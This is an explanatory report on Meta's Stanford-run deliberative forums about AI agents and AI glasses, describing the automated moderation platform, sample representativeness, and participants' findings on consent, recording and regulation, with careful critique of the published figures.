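# Meta's Community Forums on AI since 2024, held on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform

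## What are these forums, and how does a deliberation on the platform work?

In a Meta Community Forum, a sample of the public learns about a question, discusses it in small groups, and answers a survey before and after. Meta has run these forums since 2022 to collect public views on its products and policies. Three of them, one in October 2024 and two in November 2025, were about AI agents and AI glasses. AI agents are systems that carry out actions for a user as well as answering questions, and AI glasses have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. Participants met by video on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, software that runs small-group discussions without a human moderator.

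The forums use Deliberative Polling, a method James Fishkin of Stanford developed in the late 1980s. The organisers survey a sample of the population, give its members a balanced briefing, put them into small groups to talk, let them question experts, and survey them again. Participants don't have to reach agreement. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and his co-authors argue that people who volunteer their opinions rarely resemble the public, while an ordinary poll with a good sample surveys people before they have thought the issue through. A Deliberative Poll therefore estimates what the public would think if it had considered the issue under good conditions. If 80% of participants favour a proposal at the end, that does not mean 80% of the population favours it now.

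Two Stanford groups do most of the work on the forums. The Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs with Alice Siu as associate director, designs the forums, recruits participants through polling firms and publishes the results. The Crowdsourced Democracy Team, led by Ashish Goel, a professor of management science and engineering, develops the platform with the lab. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Fishkin and Siu turned to Goel because they wanted to run far more groups at once than they could train moderators for. Goel co-wrote the lab's report on an earlier Meta forum, in 2023, but not its April 2025 report on AI agents. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the 2023 forum, reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with Stanford.

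### The three events

| Event | Date | Countries | Sample | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Forum on Generative AI (AI agents) | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How proactive and personalised should AI agents be? How should agents and users interact? |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | What should people use AI agents for, and where do they see most value? |
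| Community Forum on AI Wearables (AI glasses) | November 2025 | India, United States | 580 | How will expectations of privacy change as wearables spread? Who should set the rules? |

Most of these details come from the list of forums on Meta's website. Meta gives a sample of 550 for the glasses forum, but the lab's separate country reports, published in June 2026, list 319 participants in the United States and 261 in India, a total of 580. Neither organisation explains the difference. The Industry-Wide Forum is so named because Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

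All three events ran on the platform. Its developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, give the fullest account of the software in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). They list 911 people in 133 rooms for the October 2024 forum. Their figure is higher than Meta's because they count everyone who was in a room, whereas the lab's reports count people who completed both surveys.

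In the forum before these, held in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide AI chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* calls the October 2024 event the "second" forum in its title and the "third" in its opening sentence. It was Meta's second forum on generative AI, after the one on chatbots, and its third with Stanford, after a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse and the chatbot forum. Meta also ran a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, and including it would make the October 2024 event the fourth.

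Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited each country's sample separately for the October 2024 forum. Its *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) advises treating the forum as five independent deliberations. Percentages pooled across the five countries would not describe any actual public.

### One participant's path through an event

For the glasses forum in India, a polling firm recruits participants, and Meta offers help with devices, internet access or childcare to those who need it. In the first survey, participants rate policy proposals, for instance that governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public, and take a short test of their knowledge of AI. They then get briefing materials, which an advisory committee has vetted, on the advantages and drawbacks of each proposal. They can also question a chatbot that answers only from the briefing. 85.2% of the Indian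 participants and 56.5% of the Americans used it.

At the event she joins a video room with about ten other people, all speaking Hindi. They discuss the proposals in turn and, near the end, write questions for a panel of experts. Everyone then moves to a plenary session, where experts with competing views, many of them from the advisory committee, answer the groups' questions. Small-group and plenary sessions alternate, and afterwards she answers the survey again and rates the event.

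Participants spent an average of about two hours in discussion rooms in October 2024 and 1.7 hours at each of the November 2025 events. These averages come from dividing the total room hours published by Gelauff and colleagues by the number of participants. They include people who left early and exclude reading and plenaries.

### What the software does in the room

Stanford and Meta call the platform "AI-assisted" or "AI-moderated". AI transcribes the speech, scores it for toxicity and relevance, and tracks which arguments on the agenda the group has covered. No chatbot chairs the meeting, and most of the moderation consists of queues, timers and votes.

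Microphones are off by default. A participant clicks a button to speak, gets 45 seconds, and then gives way to the next person in a queue that everyone can see. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, while the speaker's clock is stopped. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, or one person has not spoken for a set time (usually three minutes), the software displays a written prompt to speak. Some of these "nudges" mention the argument the group has discussed least.

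Gelauff and colleagues disclose in an appendix that the platform unintentionally did not show speaking nudges to participants from February 2025 to February 2026, although it logged them as shown. That period includes both November 2025 forums. The lab's June 2026 reports still list nudging among the things the platform did at the glasses forum, so on this point they describe how the platform was meant to work, not what happened. The October 2024 forum took place before the fault.

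The agenda runs on a simple rule. At the start of each item, the software takes the time left in the session, sets aside 15 minutes for writing questions, and divides the rest among the remaining items in proportion to weights that the organiser has assigned. If *T* is the time to divide and *d* is an item's weight, item *i* gets

*T* × *d*ᵢ / (*d*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *d*ₙ).

Suppose a room meets for an hour with four agenda items of equal length. Writing questions takes 15 minutes and recorded instructions take about five, which leaves 40 minutes, or ten per item. If the group finishes the first item in seven minutes, the other three get eleven minutes each. With 45-second turns, ten people could each speak about five times in the 40 minutes.

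Any participant can propose moving on from the current item. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree and at least two vote in favour. The software suggests moving on at 90% and 100% of the allotted time and forces the group to move on at 120%, or at 100% for the last item.

Each participant submits a question for the experts and then ranks the list. The software combines the rankings by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each question points for its place on every ballot. The group edits the questions in the resulting order, with the original author making the changes, and then votes for two to send to the experts. The organisers can merge similar questions from different rooms within minutes.

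A human supervisor decides how to respond to incivility, though the lab describes the platform as having "intervened". A word filter and a toxicity score flag possible abuse in the live transcript, and participants can report one another. When abuse is suspected, the software polls the rest of the room and passes the result to the supervisor, who can send a private message, silence the person for a while or remove them.

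### Comparisons with human moderators

The platform's developers made the first comparison, in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023). They compared a Japanese poll on the platform with an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic. They found that the two performed about equally well, with preliminary signs that men and women took part more equally online. The Japanese poll was apparently the April 2020 one on solar power in Tokyo, which had 157 participants. The two polls had different participants and took place at different times, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

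A Finnish experiment provides much stronger evidence. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, Herne and Grönlund report on 671 people recruited through a random sample of 30,000. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on Stanford's online platform with automated moderation. Groups of about ten discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. In all three settings, people learned and opinions moved in the same direction, with slight differences in degree. Herne adds in Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* that automated moderation costs considerably less. Stanford was a partner in the project, though Finnish researchers reported the result.

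In a third trial, in Nepal in May 2025, 268 people used an audio-only version of the platform. Gelauff and colleagues describe the trial's findings as mostly in line with Finland's. Nudges were off at the time, so it provides little evidence for or against them.

These studies give fair reason to think that automated moderation does not in itself shift opinions in ways that human moderation would not. They provide less evidence about the quality of the conversation. At the 2023 forum, Democracy Technologies saw rooms sit in silence because speakers did not realise they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds. A human moderator would probably have solved this with a brief explanation. Some people also kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated nudges.

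### What the control group can establish

Opinions can shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to a forum. For example, a product launch might make the news, or people might answer differently because they have seen the questions before. To measure these changes, a control group takes both surveys without taking part in the forum. If support for a proposal rises by 13 points among participants and by 3 in the control group, the forum accounts for about 10 points of the increase. The comparison cannot show how much of that effect came from the briefing, the discussion, the experts or the software.

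The participants and the control group also have to be alike at the start, and at the glasses forum they mostly were. In the United States, the control group gave slightly but significantly higher ratings to two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses. In India, the groups' attitudes matched, but the participants had more education.

The lab's June 2026 reports compare the participants with the control group before the event, but include no table of how the control group's views changed. The significance tests on the proposals compare participants' answers only with their own earlier ones. Attributing a shift to deliberation therefore means assuming that the control group's views did not change, which is fairly safe for a shift of 15 or 20 points but risky for one of four. Some of the movement could well come from taking the survey twice. On one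 glasses proposal, the share of Americans with no opinion or no answer fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, and the control group's second survey would show how much of that fall happens without any discussion.

The October 2024 forum had a control group of 1,033 people. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes this group and the participants as balanced on demographics and attitudes to AI.

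### How representative were the samples?

The lab calls the participants in the glasses forum "representative samples of the general population" in both countries. That description is reasonable for the United States, where 49.1% of participants were men, 24.3% lived in rural areas and 22.8% were 65 or older.

The claim that the sample was representative is hard to accept for India. The sample was 61.8% male and 63% urban, about 45% were graduates, and 62% were under 35. India's population is mostly rural and close to evenly split by sex, and only a small minority of its adults hold degrees. The lab gives no population figures for comparison and does not mention weighting. (An appendix gives 61.8% as the share of women, so either it or the main table must be mislabelled.) Under the heading "Demographic Representativeness", the report compares participants with the control group, but the two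 groups could match perfectly and both still differ from India's population.

A video event that takes hours and needs a good connection will tend to attract such people, and Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that digital formats can shut out those with little technical experience or no quiet place to talk. The Indian results are best read as the considered views of a group that is younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. This group may well include the people most likely to buy AI glasses early.

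### Participants' verdict on the platform

At the glasses forum, 87% of participants in the United States and 93.3% in India rated the event as a whole valuable. Over 90% in each country agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part. The event had no working nudges, so the credit for this belongs mainly to the queue and the time limits. The survey answer doesn't show whether quiet people used the opportunity.

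Another answer is less comfortable. Asked whether the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", 20% of Americans agreed, and 50.9% of Indians.

This cannot show that the platform changed anyone's mind, or in which direction. The nudges about neglected arguments can't be the cause, since nobody saw them. Participants saw lists of arguments for and against, heard recorded introductions to each topic and got prompts to move on, and any of these could feel like steering. The design is meant to make groups consider opposing arguments, and most participants agreed that it tried to. Someone could fairly call that influence without objecting to it.

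Part of the gap between the countries may exist because Indian participants were more willing to agree with survey statements in general. After deliberating, majorities of Indian participants said that people themselves, governments and companies should each decide how people use AI glasses in public, while a majority of Americans said this only of people themselves. Still, half the sample is a lot of people to suspect a moderator meant to be neutral of bias. The lab does not report whether opinions changed differently among those who agreed with the statement and those who did not, or which way participants thought the platform was pushing.

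## What did participants conclude about AI agents?

Participants in both forums on AI agents were willing to let an agent remember them, adapt to their culture and carry out tasks for them. They were more willing when the user decided what the agent could do and could see what it had done. The summaries by Stanford and Meta give few percentages for the main findings, so it is harder to tell how strongly participants felt.

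Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab treats the October 2024 forum as five deliberations, one for each country. But the lab and Meta usually describe participants as a single group in their summaries, so participants in one country may have disagreed with a headline finding.

CDDRL and Meta also describe the participants differently. CDDRL calls them representative samples of the general population, although when it describes the method, it claims only that they are representative by gender. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the forum as seeking feedback from "Meta's users", whereas a sample of the general population would include people who use none of Meta's products.

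### The nineteen proposals

Participants considered nineteen proposals on how agents should interact with users and how they should provide proactive, personalised help. The table gives their main preferences, as reported by CDDRL and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

| Subject | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Memory of past behaviour | Users actively choose, instead of memory being on by default or the agent asking only once |
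| Personalisation | The agent reminds users that it can personalise their experience |
| Unclear requests | The agent asks clarifying questions before it produces anything |
| Tasks done for the user | The agent is open about which tasks it completes |
| Culture and region | Agents tailored to the culture or region, over one standard agent |
| Emotional cues | The agent tells users when it is picking up on emotion and responding in a human-like way |
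| Real-life relationships | Help is more acceptable if the other person knows about it |
| Preparation | Users learn about AI before they use it |

Several of these are easy to favour. Few people will object to an agent telling them more, particularly in a survey, where they don't have to deal with the extra messages. The results are more useful where participants had to choose between two designs, or where support for something fell.

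### Consent to remember a user

For example, suppose an agent with memory books a woman's train tickets and learns that she likes aisle seats and visits a hospital every second Thursday. If memory is on by default, the agent keeps both facts unless she finds the setting and turns it off. If the agent asks only once, it probably asks when she installs it, before she has booked anything or can know that her answer will cover hospital visits. If she makes an active choice, she can let the agent keep the seat preference but not the visits. Revisable settings let her change her mind later.

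Participants preferred the active choice. CDDRL leaves their reasons to future reports, but judging from the example, one likely reason is that a single request comes when the user knows least about what she is agreeing to, and a default does not ask her at all. The case for a default is that it takes no effort, and many people never open a settings page. Choosing what an agent may remember takes time, and even someone who wants that control may press "accept all" when she is in a hurry. The result is a good reason to offer the choice, but it is weaker evidence that people would use it.

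In India, participants' approval for letting users select and update their data settings rose by 17.9%, the largest rise for any proposal, according to Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, a paper for the 2025 conference of the World Association for Public Opinion Research. The abstract does not give the starting level or make clear whether the rise is in percentage points or relative to that level.

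The figure also comes from a modest number of people. The baseline survey had 1,068 respondents, 570 people went into the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after deliberation. Those who stayed to the end may have been more interested in AI than those who dropped out. Serban gives no figure for the control group. For the 2023 chatbot forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) published the changes in the control group's ratings in an appendix. A similar table for India would show how much of the 17.9% was due to the forum.

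According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations, "especially if" transparency and user controls were in place, while Meta says "as long as" they were. The lab's wording implies that people would accept memory without these safeguards but prefer it with them, whereas Meta's implies that their support depended on the safeguards. Participants ranked active choice above a default, but they could have approved of both, so the ranking doesn't show which wording is more accurate. The share who favoured memory by default would settle the question. For example, 60% would fit the lab's wording and 30% would fit Meta's.

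### Proactive help and hidden action

An agent is proactive when it acts or makes suggestions without being asked, for example by proposing an earlier train because of a strike. Deliberation seems to have made people more comfortable with this. Participants across the forum came to agree less with the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive, according to CDDRL. Serban found that support for agents nudging their users grew significantly in India.

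He also found that Indian participants became less favourable to agents acting autonomously when transparency was not ensured, even though they became more favourable to agents that speak up first. This is some of the best evidence from the forum that people were weighing the proposals, because support for both kinds of agent would have risen if the event had simply made everyone keener on AI.

Nineteen proposals in five countries allow 95 before-and-after comparisons. If opinions hadn't changed, about five of these would still be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. A pattern that recurs across several proposals, such as the preference for transparency, is therefore more reliable than a shift on one proposal in one country.

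### Emotions and relationships

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists among its key findings that participants favoured "human-like AI agents that can respond to emotional cues". CDDRL, however, stresses that people wanted to know when an agent was doing this, and reports that support for the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI fell after deliberation. According to Serban, the Indian participants began the forum least excited about using AI for social interaction, and they were more cautious about human-like interaction and relationships than about personalisation.

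These findings can all be true. A person may like an agent that notices he is frustrated and shortens its answers, and still not want it as a companion. But someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that the public approves of AI companions, which the results do not support.

The proposals on relationships concerned agents that help users deal with other people, and participants found such help more acceptable when the other person knew about it. If an agent drafts a user's apology to a friend, for example, disclosure protects the friend, who never chose to deal with the agent. Most of the safeguards in the table protect the user, who can stop using the agent.

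An April 2025 article in Social Media Today on public opinion about chatbots as romantic partners reports figures from the 2023 forum, which don't show what participants thought in the 2024 forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* page lists the article as coverage of the 2024 results. However, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the article's sample of 1,545 people was the sample for the 2023 chatbot forum, which took place in four other countries. The 2023 agenda also asked whether users should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

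### Did people become more positive about AI?

CDDRL reports that participants in several of the five countries left the October 2024 forum with a much stronger sense of AI's benefits. More of them agreed that agents save companies time and resources and help people become more creative. More also reported having used AI. In Turkey, the share rose from nearly 70% to 84%. CDDRL takes the increase as a sign that people wanted to find out more for themselves. That is plausible, though some may have learned from the briefing that a tool they already used counted as AI.

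Participants' knowledge improved too, but they still found the technical side hard. CDDRL gives the example of hallucination, where an AI system produces false or nonsensical output. This matters for the safeguards participants favoured, because someone who doesn't expect an agent to make things up is less likely to catch the mistake when it asks for approval.

It is much harder to tell whether attitudes have changed over the years. In its US report on the glasses forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) combines three questions into a measure of how many participants saw AI as good for their lives, and compares the forums from 2023 to 2025. Nigeria and Turkey score highest. The lab reports one fall of 9.7 points, but its own figures, 54.4% and 47.2%, are only 7.2 points apart. The difference matters because two separate samples of 300 to 400 people have to differ by about seven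 or eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 9.7 points, but it might explain one of 7.2.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the figures don't form a trend. No country took part in all three years. The United States took part in 2023 and 2025, and India in 2024 and 2025, with new samples each time. The questions also differed, and participants had just spent hours discussing chatbots in 2023, agents in 2024 and glasses in 2025. A change in post-deliberation answers between years could reflect any of these differences.

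### The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025

The second forum on agents focused more on what people would let an agent do. Before the event, the organisers said in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* that they expected agents to carry out a great many transactions for users. They wanted to help companies anticipate what users want, build trust, and help the industry develop common standards. Six companies took part, including PayPal and DoorDash, for which agents that spend customers' money are a practical concern.

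According to Gelauff and colleagues, participants in the United States and India met in 68 rooms for two sessions scheduled to total 2.5 hours, compared with three sessions totaling three hours in October 2024. Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some also served on the expert panels.

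Participants favoured agents for low-risk and repetitive tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action.

This is more useful to a company than a flat yes or no to agents in finance, because it specifies when a person should make the decision. But it leaves open how often the agent should ask for approval. Asking at every step saves the user little work, but if the agent asks only at the end, the user may not be able to check its choice easily. For example, a patient could approve a repeat prescription without noticing that the agent had the dose wrong.

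Meta reports that participants consistently gave priority to knowing when they were dealing with an AI agent. It also reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They preferred this tailoring to be based on what users told the agents rather than on automatic inference from location or language.

The October 2024 participants had already preferred tailored agents. The new finding is that participants wanted the agent to ask about a user's culture rather than infer it. An agent might infer that someone writing in Hindi is Hindu and suggest gifts for Diwali, but the user could be Christian or Muslim. Asking avoids that mistake but adds one more question. The preference also fits the earlier results on memory and clarifying questions, where people wanted the agent to ask. India is the only country that took part in both forums, with a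 new sample each time, so the agreement between the two is reassuring but doesn't show that the same people kept their views.

Neither organisation's summary includes percentages for the proposals, so "favoured" could mean 55% or 85%, and the summaries mostly don't show how Americans and Indians differed. Before the event, the lab promised to make the findings public. It has issued only a short release, which refers readers to Alice Siu for a full briefing, and an "Overall Summary" on Google Drive that Gelauff and colleagues cite. By contrast, the lab published separate, detailed reports for each country on the glasses forum held in the same month.

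### A separate survey with numbers

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the Industry-Wide Forum, asked similar questions in a separate survey of more than a thousand people in several regions of the world who did not take part in the forum. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten respondents preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even when asking made the system slower. Because respondents had to accept a slower system, this result is more persuasive than one from a plain question about control.

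Respondents also cared about what happens after a mistake. Of those who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important. Unlike a requirement for prior approval, a remedy afterwards still helps a user who approved an action without understanding it.

The survey's findings on permission agree with the forum's, and they came from different people and a different method. The two aren't fully independent, however, because the Collective Intelligence Project contributed its findings to the forum and helped vet the briefing. The forum's participants may therefore have read material influenced by the survey.

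### The 2026 forum

Siu announced another Industry-Wide Forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a broader scope, in the release on the November 2025 results. As of early December 2026, there are no published results, and it is unclear whether the forum has taken place.

A seminar notice on the *Information Technology* page of Stanford's FSI, which houses CDDRL, describes a "recently completed" 2026 Industry-Wide Forum. The year is almost certainly a mistake, because the notice links to the release on the November 2025 event and names the same six companies. The lab's page for its July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 forum.

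## What did participants conclude about AI glasses?

Participants in both countries wanted the wearer to decide when AI glasses record. They differed over who should make the rules for glasses in public. Americans preferred to leave it to individuals, while Indians supported government rules about as strongly as individual choice.

The evidence is much better than for the forums on agents because the lab's two country reports include full tables. The samples were 319 Americans and 261 Indians. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the results, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, give the sizes as 300 and 250, which may be recruitment targets or rounded figures.

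### What the glasses may process and record

Participants rated three proposals. Under the first, the glasses always process the wearer's surroundings and automatically choose when to record. Under the second, they identify what to record but interrupt the wearer to ask permission. Under the third, the wearer controls when the AI processes the surroundings, and the glasses record only when told to. The table shows how much support each proposal received.

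| Proposal | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses record without the wearer's involvement | 18.2% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 39.4% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| Wearer controls processing and recording | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 81.2% |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab puts final support for recording without the wearer's involvement at 29.4% in the text of its India report but at 39.4% in the table. The table's figure is almost certainly right, because it matches the stated fall of 13.1 points and makes the shares for, against, in the middle and undecided add up to 100%.

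Even with the smaller fall, this was the biggest change in opinion in India. Just over half the Indian participants began in favour of glasses that record on their own, and 51.8% ended opposed. Support for control by the wearer was already 81% at the start and hardly changed. In its report on the 2023 chatbot forum, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab points out that an opinion people keep after hearing the counterarguments is also a considered judgement.

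Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support more than one. In India, 81.2% supported control by the wearer and 76.1% supported glasses that ask first. These add up to 157.3%, so at least 57.3% supported both. Most Indian participants would apparently accept glasses that watch and make suggestions, provided they don't record without permission. American participants were much less supportive of that arrangement.

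In all three proposals, any permission comes from the wearer. Participants also worried about people not wearing the glasses, and one said that constant processing would "disrespect other people that may not want to be captured". A wearer with complete control can still film a stranger on a bus, so the 85.5% is good evidence of what people want from their own glasses but weak evidence of what they would accept from other people's.

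Participants made exceptions for emergencies and disability. Someone suggested that the glasses could turn themselves on to record in an emergency. Others pointed out that a person with poor sight might want text read aloud without granting permission each time. The lab does not say how many participants agreed. The glasses could detect an emergency only if some processing were already running.

### How to read the tables

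The American result on glasses that ask permission first shows why support can mislead when read alone.

| US answers on glasses that ask first | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 41.3% | 46.0% | +4.7 |
| Oppose | 29.4% | 32.9% | +3.5 |
| In the middle | 14.4% | 16.7% | +2.3 |
| Don't know or no answer | 14.9% | 4.4% | −10.5 |
| Average rating | 5.565 | 5.606 | +0.04 |

The lab does not state the rating scale in either report. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10, with a separate "no opinion" option, at Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums. The averages here fit that scale. People who choose "no opinion" give no number, so they count in the percentages but not in the averages.

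Deliberation helped people form an opinion on this proposal, but there is no sign that it made them more favourable overall. Support rose by 4.7 points, opposition and middle ratings also rose, and the three increases add up to the 10.5-point fall in "don't know". Among participants who gave a rating, support was 48.5% before deliberation and 48.1% after. The P-value for the change in the average is 0.865, meaning that if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this big about 87% of the time.

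Deliberation could still have changed many individual minds, because an average stays the same when equal numbers of people move up and down by equal amounts. Goyal and colleagues looked for such changes at the two earlier forums. They ranked people by their ratings and used Kendall's τ to measure how well that order held. It equals 1 if nobody changes places and falls as more people do. It was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% of the opinion questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so deliberation had changed who agreed with whom. Nobody has published this analysis for the glasses forum.

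Support figures can also understate a change in opinion. American support for glasses that record on their own fell by only 2.2 points, but opposition rose by 18 points, mostly because people who had been undecided or neutral came to oppose them. The average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.4, a statistically significant drop. "Don't know" answers matter less in India, where they rarely exceeded 5% even before the event.

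### Ten years from now

The lab put the same three proposals to participants again, asking them to imagine a world ten years ahead in which many people wear AI glasses. The answers were much the same. Support for control by the wearer was 82.6% in the United States and 79.2% in India, while support for recording without the wearer's involvement was 16.2% in the United States and 42.2% in India.

Many participants expected the technology to handle autonomous recording better by then, often provided users could adjust the settings as they do on a phone. They still worried about bystanders and data security, and some added that people might lose their independence or ability to think critically.

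Participants didn't expect to get used to AI glasses even if everyone had them, although people often do get used to devices that become common. They were predicting their reactions to a situation they hadn't experienced. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab suggests that firsthand experience with wearables would help people understand what the devices can do.

### Who should set the rules?

Participants also rated proposals about who should decide how people use AI glasses in public, at work or school, and in private. The table shows support after deliberation.

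| Who decides | Public: US | Public: India | Work or school: US | Work or school: India | Private: US | Private: India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 67.9% | 71.4% | 49.4% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| The workplace or school | – | – | 80.4% | 79.6% | – | – |
| Governments | 38.9% | 74.1% | 36.0% | 70.5% | 15.2% | 47.3% |
| Companies | 23.9% | 53.3% | 34.1% | 55.5% | 15.2% | 42.4% |
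| The AI assistant | 19.6% | 50.0% | 18.7% | 48.7% | 16.0% | 41.5% |
| No rules | 24.3% | 37.0% | 17.4% | 36.8% | 45.4% | 47.1% |

Participants could support more than one option, and at least 45.5% of those in India supported both government rules and individual choice in public. The two can be compatible. For example, a government could ban recording in hospitals and leave other decisions to the wearer. In the discussions, many participants wanted governments and companies to set basic protections, especially on consent to being recorded.

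Other combinations of answers make less sense. At least 11.1% of Indian participants supported both government rules in public and no rules there at all. Some people may have misread a question. Indian participants may also have tended to agree with survey statements, in which case comparing the two countries on a single row exaggerates their differences.

The gap between two options within each country is a safer comparison. For use in public, American participants favoured individual choice over government rules by 29 points, while Indian participants favoured government rules by 2.7 points. If Indian participants tended to agree with whatever was proposed, their support for both options would rise, so that tendency can't easily explain the difference between the countries.

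Indian participants rated individual choice above government rules before deliberation, at 7.4 to 6.5. Afterwards they rated government rules at 7.0 and individual choice at 6.9, which the announcement describes as a "slight preference" for government rules. They described government as having the strongest authority over public affairs. Americans were more inclined to distrust government's motives and competence, and doubted that it could enforce such rules. American support for government rules rose by 7.3 points, but "don't know" responses fell by 7.4 points and the average rating barely changed.

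For workplaces and schools, about 80% of participants in each country wanted the institution to decide. In the United States, this was up from 62.7%, and the average rating shifted more than for any other proposal there. Participants worried about students cheating, and about privacy and data security at work. Indian participants also wanted a role for government. The support for "companies" is hard to interpret because the word could equally mean employers or the firms that make the glasses.

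In private settings, most participants in both countries wanted wearers to decide, though many said that anyone in a shared space should get the others' consent before recording. Some feared that companies or governments would use private footage for surveillance.

After deliberating, more Indian participants supported than opposed leaving decisions to the AI assistant in public settings (50.0% to 39.9%) and at work or school. Opponents led only in private settings, by 45.6% to 41.5%. These figures, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's India report, contradict its conclusion that participants "rejected" the idea. Deliberation did make participants much warier of it in public settings, where support had started at 62.4%. Many still saw uses for it, such as having the assistant check a map to see whether the wearer is in a government building where recording is forbidden.

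### Would the glasses be useful?

Indian participants expected far more from AI glasses than American participants did. After deliberation, 84.8% of Indians agreed that glasses would help them do what they need to do at work, compared with 35.8% of Americans. For daily life, the figures were 74.2% and 39.1%. The gap may partly reflect experience with AI, since 57.9% of the Americans spent no time using AI tools for work or school. The Indians' higher expectations may also help explain why they were more open to glasses that record on their own.

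In both countries, participants thought glasses would be more valuable for developing skills in office jobs than in hands-on work such as construction or farming. That is a little surprising, since glasses leave the hands free.

### What participants learned

Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about AI before and after the event. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

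| Question | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% | 35.2% | 33.4% |
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% | 39.0% | 47.9% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

Participants in both countries learned the most about "frontier AI", a term for the most advanced systems. They learned much less about how AI works, and almost nothing about the data that language models use. Scores on the data question were very low for multiple choice. The lab refers to "the correct answers" in the plural, so participants may have had to pick several options to get it right, which would make guessing much harder.

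After an event about AI wearables, only a third of Indian participants could identify the best description of an AI wearable. The question's wording or its Hindi translation may have confused them, since they had just spent hours discussing glasses. If the question was clear, many of them were judging proposals about a kind of product they could not define.

People don't need to know how a language model learns in order to decide whether they want to be asked before their glasses record. That knowledge matters more when they decide what data to share with an AI company.

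### The missing results on data sharing

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says participants considered the trade-offs of sharing data in exchange for better products, but it gives no overall result for either country. The only figures are in its US report, which compares urban, suburban and rural participants. After deliberation, their average ratings were 4.47, 4.64 and 3.13 respectively for sharing financial data to get help with money or taxes, and 5.75, 5.74 and 4.07 for sharing preferences to get personal recommendations, such as holiday plans.

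Weighting each group's average by its share of the sample gives rough estimates of the missing American averages, about 4.2 for financial data and 5.3 for preferences. The same method gives 3.08 for an earlier rating of glasses that record on their own, close to the published 3.115. If the scale runs from 0 to 10, Americans leaned slightly against sharing financial data and were close to neutral on preferences. There are no comparable figures for India.

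### Claims about culture and emotion

In its announcement, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also reports that participants preferred wearables tailored to their culture and region over standardised global designs, and that there was "broad support for AI agents capable of responding to emotional cues". Neither national report contains any proposal, result or discussion on either subject.

The claims about culture and emotion closely resemble what Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reported from the October 2024 forum on agents, and the claim about culture also matches Meta's account of the Industry-Wide Forum. The claim about emotion refers to "AI agents" even in the announcement about glasses. Meta's summary of the glasses forum includes neither claim.

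Someone probably carried the claims over from an earlier forum. The lab may instead have asked these questions and left the answers out of its reports, as it did with most of the data-sharing results. Until it publishes those answers, there is no good reason to cite either claim as a finding about AI glasses.

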